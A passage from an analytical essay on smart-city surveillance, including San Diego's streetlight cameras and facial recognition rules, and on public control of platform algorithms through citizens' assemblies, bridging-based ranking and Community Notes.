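San Diego later tried again with 500 streetlight cameras. The San Diego Police Department promised in its *Surveillance Impact Report Smart Streetlights* (2024) that these would not use facial recognition either. But they did read licence plates, although the City Attorney had assured residents in 2020 that the first cameras did not. Residents feared that data from the plate readers, supplied by a company called Flock, would help the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Gotta (2026) reported in *Local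 ACLU Foundation sues city of San Diego, police department* that the local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued the city over the plate readers in September 2026 on privacy grounds. On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to suspend the plate readers and 5–2 to reject the policy governing the cameras, according to Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*. Under the contract, worth nearly $12 million, the city could not keep just the cameras or just the plate readers.

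### The five harms

Williams sorted the dangers into five harms, the gravest being totalitarianism. Williams calls it totalitarian for a government to track identifiable people without their consent, an informed vote or a protection such as a warrant. The argument draws on Hannah Arendt, who held that tyrannies depend on isolating people and destroying the public realm where they could act together. In one of the report's cases, Washington, D.C., did not disclose its facial recognition system until court documents about a protest mentioned it. That was a serious failure of accountability, but a city whose courts expose such a system is not totalitarian. The report also includes Xinjiang, where the Chinese government uses facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, and using the same word for Washington makes Xinjiang harder to describe.

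Panopticonism takes its name from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether anyone is watching and so behave as if someone always is. Williams thought that constant tracking would make people in a city behave the same way. Baltimore's police had filmed the city from a surveillance plane. A federal appeals court ruled that the footage let officers deduce a great deal from people's movements, and that using it without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

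Williams cited Detroit as an example of discrimination. Police there had arrested innocent people after facial recognition misidentified them. Williams expected better software to reduce such errors, but pointed out that it would also make it easier to target a minority deliberately.

The report's example of privatization is Sidewalk Labs, which wanted to collect data on energy, parking, transport and waste in its Toronto district and set up markets for access to them. If a company controls the data a city uses to run its services, residents cannot vote the company out and may have no right to see its records. Sidewalk Labs dropped the plan, citing a weak property market.

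The writer Evgeny Morozov uses the term "solutionism" for treating a political or moral problem as one that technology can solve. For example, Utah agreed to a five-year, $20.7 million contract with Banjo, a company that promised to analyse traffic cameras, social media and emergency calls in real time, and even to produce a "solution for homelessness". A state auditor found that Banjo's software had no AI capabilities.

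### Do the cases show a general tendency?

Williams called the cases a "highlight reel" of cautionary tales. They come from many countries, so the problem is not limited to American police. But Williams chose them because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often things go wrong. A researcher could measure that by listing every city that bought streetlights with cameras in 2016 and counting how many had given footage to the police five years later. In some of the report's cases, companies pulled back instead. The report covers the retreat from Toronto, and also Cisco's decision to stop offering its smart city platform in 2020 because cities short of cash wanted narrower products.

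San Diego offers better evidence that surveillance tends to expand to new uses, because it shows how this happens. Once the footage existed, a detective with an unsolved murder had good reason to ask for it, asking took little effort, and nobody had to vote on the change. After the footage had helped with murders, it was easier to justify looking at it for vandalism. Other cities that store identifying data give their police the same incentives. Goodman and Paul, however, blamed the lack of clear data rules and a public watchdog, which implies that a city with both could have avoided the outcome. The tendency is real, but cities can resist it, and San Diego has now switched its cameras off twice.

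Williams gave another answer to the charge of alarmism in *What's so Dangerous About Smart Cities Anyway?*, a December 2020 Belfer Center post, recalling a colleague's remark that people had thought campaigners on nuclear risk extreme before Chernobyl. This is a fair reason to plan for the worst, even if the worst is rare, but it does not show that surveillance is the usual result of smart cities.

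The report is also too dismissive of the benefits. Williams wrote that few high-profile cases had shown the promised gains in security. The San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* (2023) reports that detectives obtained evidence from the first streetlights 322 times and found it critical or helpful 185 times. After a gunman killed a worker at a fried-chicken restaurant in 2019, the footage led detectives to a suspect, whom they traced to Memphis. Footage from the lights also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

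The police list is also a selection of successes, and it gives no estimate of how many of those cases detectives would have solved anyway. Its total is hard to reconcile with the San Diego City Attorney's January 2020 announcement that the footage had already helped solve more than 200 crimes. Even so, Williams wanted communities to decide what they would trade for safety from surveillance, and they can't do that without a fair account of what the cameras achieve.

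### What Williams asked for

The report ends with ten calls to action, most of which give work to legislatures, companies and advocates alike. Six of them depend mainly on legislatures and city governments:

- strictly limit police access to identifying data;
- end high-tech profiling of particular groups;
- minimise the collection and use of identifying data everywhere;
- give people redress when someone misuses their data, for example by letting them sue;
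- make public technology and its data transparent;
- build up spaces, such as advisory bodies, where communities can make decisions.

The other four fall mostly to advocates, scholars and residents, although governments can help:

- question whether technology can solve a given social problem;
- challenge the stories that officials tell with data;
- explore how data could serve democratic goals;
- imagine new democratic rights.

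None of the calls to action is specifically for companies, but Williams wanted them to refuse to sell profiling tools to governments, publish police requests for data, and find business models that do not create markets in data that identifies people.

Williams's report lists existing measures on facial recognition that "should be expanded", rather than drafting a rule. They include Amnesty International's call for a ban, restrictions on government use in 20 cities and counties, a bill in Congress for a moratorium on federal use, limits on private use in New York City and Oregon, and pauses by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft on sales to governments. Williams plainly leaned towards prohibition. But the list mixes bans with weaker rules and sets out no exceptions, so a legislator could not learn from it whether the police should be able to use facial recognition to search for a kidnapped child.

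Williams had been more specific in January 2021, in written testimony to the New York City Council's technology committee. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the police to disclose their surveillance tools. In *Statement of Rebecca Williams*, Williams (2021) asked the committee to check whether the act covered smart city technology, and to extend it to other departments. A law limited to police technology could easily have missed San Diego's streetlights, because the city's environmental officials had promoted them. Williams also listed harms much like those in the later report and urged cities not to pursue a project unless the community supports it, but admitted that this leaves open whether "the community" is the neighbourhood or the city, and whether a majority is enough.

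### Bans or guardrails

CSIS's *Facial Recognition Technology* argued against bans in the same year. It said that critics relied on outdated figures and confused facial recognition with "facial characterization", which guesses a person's age, sex or race. Williams's report confuses the two when it cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found error rates below 1 per cent for light-skinned men and at least 20 per cent for dark-skinned women. The study tested software that guesses sex, not software that matches faces. Williams also had evidence from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had found high rates of false matches for Asian, African American and Native American faces. CSIS replied that the institute's 2021 tests showed dramatic improvement, and that the more accurate systems were less likely to make errors based on race or gender.

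CSIS wanted Congress to set national rules for facial recognition. These would limit the permitted uses, require public disclosure of those uses and a warrant for some searches, and control how long agencies keep images and whether they can reuse them for another purpose. They would also require audits and a way to appeal, and bar police from accepting a match without further investigation. Some states already had similar rules. Utah required two employees to agree on a probable match before the police received it, and Washington state barred agencies from using the software to record how people exercise their First Amendment rights. By CSIS's count, two states and 19 municipalities had banned government use altogether.

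The proposed control on reuse would have dealt with much of what went wrong in San Diego. CSIS's case against bans is less convincing. It argued that stopping the development of facial recognition would mean stopping the development of AI, but a city ban on police use does not stop anyone from developing the software. CSIS also judged the risks small once people stop confusing the two kinds of software. That answers the worry about errors but does little for protesters who fear being correctly identified by the police.

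In January 2024 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine took a position between the two. Its news release, *Advances in Facial Recognition Technology Have Outpaced Laws, Regulations* (Blatt, 2024), distinguishes harms caused by errors from harms caused by misuse, and adds that misuse matters more as the software improves. The committee did not want an overall ban, and it considered uses such as unlocking a phone harmless. But it thought some other uses might be worrying enough to prohibit, and it asked Congress to consider legislation on surveillance that chills political activity. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI sponsored the study.

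### The rules in 2026

American law has moved towards guardrails on facial recognition, written by states and cities rather than Congress. Virginia and New Orleans replaced bans with conditional permission in 2022. Baltimore's moratorium lapsed at the end of that year, and California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras the next day. Maryland has limited police use to serious crimes since 2024. Detroit settled a wrongful-arrest lawsuit that year by agreeing not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match. Some cities, including Boston and Portland, Oregon, chose bans and did not replace them with conditional permission.

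Congress has not passed the moratorium that Williams supported, or any other general law on police use of facial recognition. Federal agencies have expanded their use of the technology. Williams had warned of a plan to photograph nearly every foreigner who crosses the US border and keep the images for 75 years, and the Department of Homeland Security adopted that plan as a rule in late 2025. Immigration officers also began using a phone app that year to identify people in the street by their faces.

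Williams's other calls have had mixed results. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not. Williams had hoped civil liberties groups would win a case over Los Angeles's collection of scooter location data, but they lost. Local oversight has made more progress, at least in San Diego, where the council had a surveillance policy to vote on in 2026 but had no such control in 2016.

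The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI, a supplier to American police, built its own. But the ban on police use applies only to live identification. If officers record a march and run the footage through the software the next day, the act's less strict rules for high-risk systems apply. Those rules would also cover searches like the ones San Diego's detectives made, which took place after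 the event.

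## Public control of platform algorithms

In the 2018 lecture, Carter complained that the Zuckerberg hearings had led nowhere, then imagined what Congress might have asked for. Facebook's recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees, mostly picks whatever earns the company the most from advertising. Other algorithms could choose based on the user's past choices or what everyone else is watching. One might share its profits with the people whose data it uses, and another might carry only what professional journalists had selected. Carter wanted people to switch between these like television channels, comparing them and paying accordingly. A public commission would write rules for all the channels that went beyond the usual bans on terrorism and child pornography.

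He preferred this to breaking Facebook up because he expected the pieces to compete for the lowest common denominator. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that each piece would still earn its money from advertising, and one that made its feed calmer would lose viewing time to the others.

The commission is the weaker half of the idea. Carter's example of a content rule, the married couple's twin beds in *I Love Lucy*, shows how quickly such rules become outdated. The broadcasting industry, rather than a public commission, also made those rules. An American commission that made rules about lawful posts would soon face First Amendment challenges, and in 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about its feed can be protected expression. The channels are easier to arrange. Since 2023 the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed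 that does not rely on profiling the user.

Aviv Ovadya, a TAPP fellow in 2021–22, doubted that giving users a choice of feeds would be enough. In *Towards Platform Democracy*, a Belfer Center working paper from October 2021, he noted that few people change such settings, and that those most likely to fall into extremism often go looking for it. In *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), he added that choice does little about what people produce. A politician who gains attention by insulting opponents will keep doing so as long as enough users pick a feed that rewards it. Ovadya would accept a choice of feeds if all of them met a common minimum, just as people may buy any car that meets safety standards. This is close to Carter's commission and raises the question of who should write the minimum.

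### Platform democracy

Ovadya thought neither chief executives nor governments were well placed to control platform algorithms. Chief executives make most of the decisions, under pressure from governments, and neither group is reliably rewarded for serving the public. A politician who rules on political advertising has a stake in the result, and an authoritarian government wants to entrench its own power. Many executives would gladly give up decisions that anger somebody whatever they choose. Facebook had tried referendums, but hardly anyone took part. About 670,000 people voted in the last one, in 2012, and the company had said the result would be binding only if about 300 million did.

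Ovadya's alternative, platform democracy, would put contested policies to representative groups of the public chosen by lot, modeled on citizens' assemblies. He worked through an example about political advertising on Facebook in the United States.

Zuckerberg pays a fixed sum to an independent organisation that specialises in running assemblies. He asks it to have an assembly decide which types of political ads Facebook should allow and with what targeting, and commits in advance to how he will treat the answer. The organisation invites politicians, officials, campaigners, academics and Facebook's own staff to argue for the policies they prefer. It asks every American user, and perhaps non-users whom the ads affect, to enter a lottery. It then draws about 100 people from those who agree, so that their backgrounds match the population's, pays them, and helps with things like childcare and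 internet access.

The members spend one to three weekends learning about the subject. They hear the invited speakers, can call others, and talk in small groups led by trained facilitators. They then spend at least one more weekend drafting proposals, amending them and voting on each. The public can watch the hearings, but the small groups meet in private. Ovadya thought the process could take less than three months.

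Ovadya suggested that Facebook carry out any lawful proposal that won more than 70 per cent of the vote, and explain in detail any refusal of a proposal that won more than 50 per cent. Suppose 78 members vote to stop campaigns from targeting people by religion, 56 vote to ban political ads in the week before an election, and 35 vote to ban them altogether. Facebook would have to stop the religious targeting and either adopt the one-week ban or explain why not, but it could ignore the total ban. However, Ovadya joined the two commitments with "and/or", so a company could follow his model by promising only explanations.

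Ovadya pointed to assemblies on abortion in Ireland, climate policy in France and nuclear power in South Korea, writing that each had produced a broad mandate. The assemblies do show that ordinary people can work through a hard question, but what happened afterwards varied. South Korea's government resumed building two reactors, as its panel had recommended. Irish law changed only after a referendum. President Macron promised to pass on the French proposals "without filter" and then weakened or dropped many of them. In February 2021, eight months before Ovadya's paper, the French members gave their government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

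### Objections to the assembly

A company that sets the question can keep important issues off the assembly's agenda. In Ovadya's example, the members decide on political ads but not on whether the feed should maximise viewing time. He suggested that a body like Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's moderation decisions, could set the agenda independently. This would help, although Facebook created that board and funds it through a trust.

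Nobody could make the company keep its promise either. Ovadya relied on its self-interest, because an assembly spares the chief executive an unwelcome decision and a public mandate may help a platform resist a bullying government. This reasoning is most convincing when the company doesn't much mind what the assembly decides. That is true of political advertising, since Zuckerberg had estimated in 2019 that politicians' ads would bring in less than 0.5 per cent of Facebook's revenue. A vote against ranking by engagement would threaten most of Facebook's other revenue, giving an executive who had promised to obey it a strong reason to back out.

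Cost is a smaller worry. Ovadya said that assemblies cost a tiny fraction of what elections and referendums do, though he gave no budget. An assembly's three months would be quick for a new law but too slow for responding to a riot. He cited guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that assemblies suit dilemmas about values, difficult trade-offs and long-term issues. An assembly could therefore decide in advance what Facebook should do in a riot and leave the company's staff to carry it out.

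Making the assembly representative is harder. People who volunteer to spend several weekends on political ads probably care more about politics than other users do, even if the lottery matches them by age, sex and region. Ovadya proposed recruiting as widely as possible and giving participants enough support. Chance can also affect the result in a group of 100. If 65 per cent of all users would back a proposal after the same process, about one random assembly in eight would still give it more than 70 votes and bind the company to it.

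For a global platform, Ovadya proposed starting with one country and one main language, then building up to assemblies drawn from the whole world. Some international pilots had already supported participants who could not read. He thought that the safety of participants living under authoritarian governments would depend on the case, but hoped that a global assembly's verdict would make it harder for such a government to claim that its censorship served the population. But if 100 seats were allocated by world population, India would have about 18 and the United States four, and there would be a roughly even chance that nobody came from Myanmar, where UN investigators found that Facebook had helped to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. National assemblies would still be necessary, because a worldwide majority is a poor judge of a danger that falls mainly on one small country.

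### Bridging-based ranking

Ovadya thought an assembly should tell platforms to use bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that get a positive response from people who usually disagree with each other. Ranking by engagement instead puts first whatever users are most likely to click on, reply to or keep watching. People pay attention to threats and enemies for good evolutionary reasons, so divisive posts do well, and people who want attention learn to write them. Chronological feeds do not solve this, because they reward whoever posts most.

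Suppose 100 supporters of the Green party and 100 of the Blue party see the same four posts. A simple bridging score multiplies the share of Greens who like a post by the share of Blues who do, which gives the chance that one Green and one Blue, picked at random, both like it.

| Post | Green likes | Blue likes | Angry replies | Total reactions | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Blue politicians | 50 | 2 | 40 | 92 | 1% |
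| Kitten video | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 16% |
| Photo of a Green rally | 40 | 4 | 10 | 54 | 1.6% |
| Explanation of a new asylum rule | 25 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 5% |

Ranking by engagement puts the attack first and the explanation last, while ranking by bridging puts the kittens first, the explanation second and the attack last. Ovadya accepted that platforms might also need a way to promote important information over frivolous posts that bridge divides. The score can be calculated without analysing the posts' content, so it could work for video and for languages that software handles badly. A real platform would have to infer the groups from past behaviour, and the choice of groups matters because a small minority that belongs to neither camp has no influence on the score in the table.

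Clyde (2022) responded to an earlier version of the proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Clyde feared that a system optimised for agreement would treat disagreement as a fault, and asked whether climate campaigners would have to soften their news. Clyde also argued that assemblies are democratic because their members leave with opinions they can endorse after reflection, whereas a ranking formula influences people without involving them.

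Ovadya conceded that heavy-handed bridging might hamper activism. He called for research on how to tell constructive from destructive conflict, and for a democratic process to set the goals. This answer is fair in principle, but his timetable weakens it, because he wanted platforms to make bridging the default before any assembly had met. He argued that nobody had voted for engagement ranking either. In 1960, a call for desegregation would have scored badly among white Southerners, and the campaigners could not have waited for the research.

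How much feeds contribute to division is also uncertain, as Ovadya acknowledged. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months and found no measurable change in their polarisation. In a 2024 experiment on X, however, pushing hostile partisan posts down the feed for ten days made users feel modestly warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment could test Ovadya's main hope, that politicians and journalists would behave differently once a whole platform stopped rewarding hostility.

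### The Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative

Carter took up platforms again in August 2021, when he and Nancy Gibbs, a former editor of *Time* who directed the Shorenstein Center, became co-chairs of the new, joint Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative. Its researchers consulted more than 100 experts and others with a stake in the subject. They published their conclusions in *Towards Digital Platforms and Public Purpose* in July 2023, after Carter's death.

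The team sorted the dangers into seven categories, each covering harm to individuals and to communities. The categories are health and safety, money, privacy, social life and reputation, work, sovereignty, and public goods such as local news. Under money, for example, a phishing scam hurts one person, while lenders who use social media data to market predatory loans can hurt a whole group. The team left misinformation off the list because it treated misinformation as a cause of harm. If someone reads that mugwort induces abortions and takes it, the team counts the injury as the risk. The researchers hoped that Republicans and Democrats who could not agree about speech might agree about children's health. They might, but someone would still have to decide whether to take down the post about mugwort, which would revive the disagreement about speech.

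Regulators cannot judge how likely or severe a harm is without data that the companies keep to themselves. The team admitted that it is often unclear whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people use more of it. (Elsewhere in the same report, it blamed addictive features for a rise in teenage depression.) So it wanted disclosure first, then agreed ways to measure harm, then standards developed by companies and outside experts, which Congress could eventually make compulsory. The team took the regulation of medicines as a precedent and, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's summary, saw the Food and Drug Administration as a possible model for a platform regulator.

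The voluntary stage has proved fragile. The team cited the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, through which advertisers set standards for the content their ads appeared beside, as an encouraging example. The alliance closed in August 2024, days after X sued over an alleged advertising boycott. The EU also started with voluntary codes, on hate speech in 2016 and disinformation in 2018, before its Digital Services Act imposed binding duties. In December 2025, the EU fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

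OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a self-regulatory body, modelled on the American brokerage industry's, to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the brokers' body works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, while the AI body has no such oversight.

### Trials by Meta and the AI developers

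Facebook's parent company, Meta, began testing deliberation in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation involving 257 people from five countries. A forum on bullying in virtual reality followed, with more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, judged such processes feasible and said they produced practical recommendations, although it had helped to run them.

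In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if a person had to approve the final action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the forum, reported in *People Shaping AI* that academics and civil society groups had vetted the briefing materials and that more companies would join another forum in 2026.

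These forums borrow the learning phase of Ovadya's assembly and its lottery's aim of a representative sample, but they don't transfer power to participants. Participants answer surveys before and after their discussions instead of drafting proposals and voting on them. Meta chooses subjects that it considers significant, difficult and broad, and says the findings "inform" its decisions. The only concrete result it cites is a tool for muting abusive speech in virtual worlds. Its list of forums, updated in June 2026, includes none about what Facebook's feed should reward or which political ads it should carry.

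AI developers have kept control in much the same way. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and trained an experimental version on them. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported in *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) that respondents largely agreed with the document and that it had made changes where they did not, but OpenAI decided which changes to make. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment as initial steps. Ovadya now runs the AI & Democracy Foundation, whose team has helped several leading AI laboratories with similar pilots.

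Bridging has spread further, mostly through Community Notes, the system X uses to attach users' corrections to misleading posts. Twitter, as X then was, had begun it as Birdwatch in January 2021, so the idea did not come from Ovadya, who cited it as an early example. The software predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating and i_u measures how generous the user is. The two *f* terms place the user and the note on a spectrum of opinion that the software infers from past ratings. When only one side likes a note, f_u × f_n accounts for its popularity. The remaining term, i_n, is high only if people found the note more helpful than their opinions would predict. X generally publishes a note once i_n reaches 0.4.

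Published notes work fairly well. Researchers found in 2025 that attaching a note cut a post's later reposts by almost half. But more than 90 per cent of notes never appear, often because too few users from both sides have rated them, and those that do may appear after the post has already spread. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its American fact-checkers with a similar system. By that September its contributors had written about 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published 6 per cent. YouTube and TikTok have tried notes too. All of these systems use bridging to choose corrections, which is a much smaller job than ordering the whole feed. Zuckerberg also decided on Meta's change himself, less than two weeks before Donald Trump, a fierce critic of the fact-checkers, returned to the White House. Platform democracy was meant to replace this way of making decisions.

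Some advocates now want to take the decision to convene an assembly away from companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, call for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI laboratories and governments. They argue that rival laboratories and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that evaluators who work for the laboratories and use the laboratories' own thresholds cannot create that trust. An independent assembly could set its own agenda, which Ovadya's example did not allow. But no laboratory or government would have promised it anything, so its members would have to persuade them after the vote.
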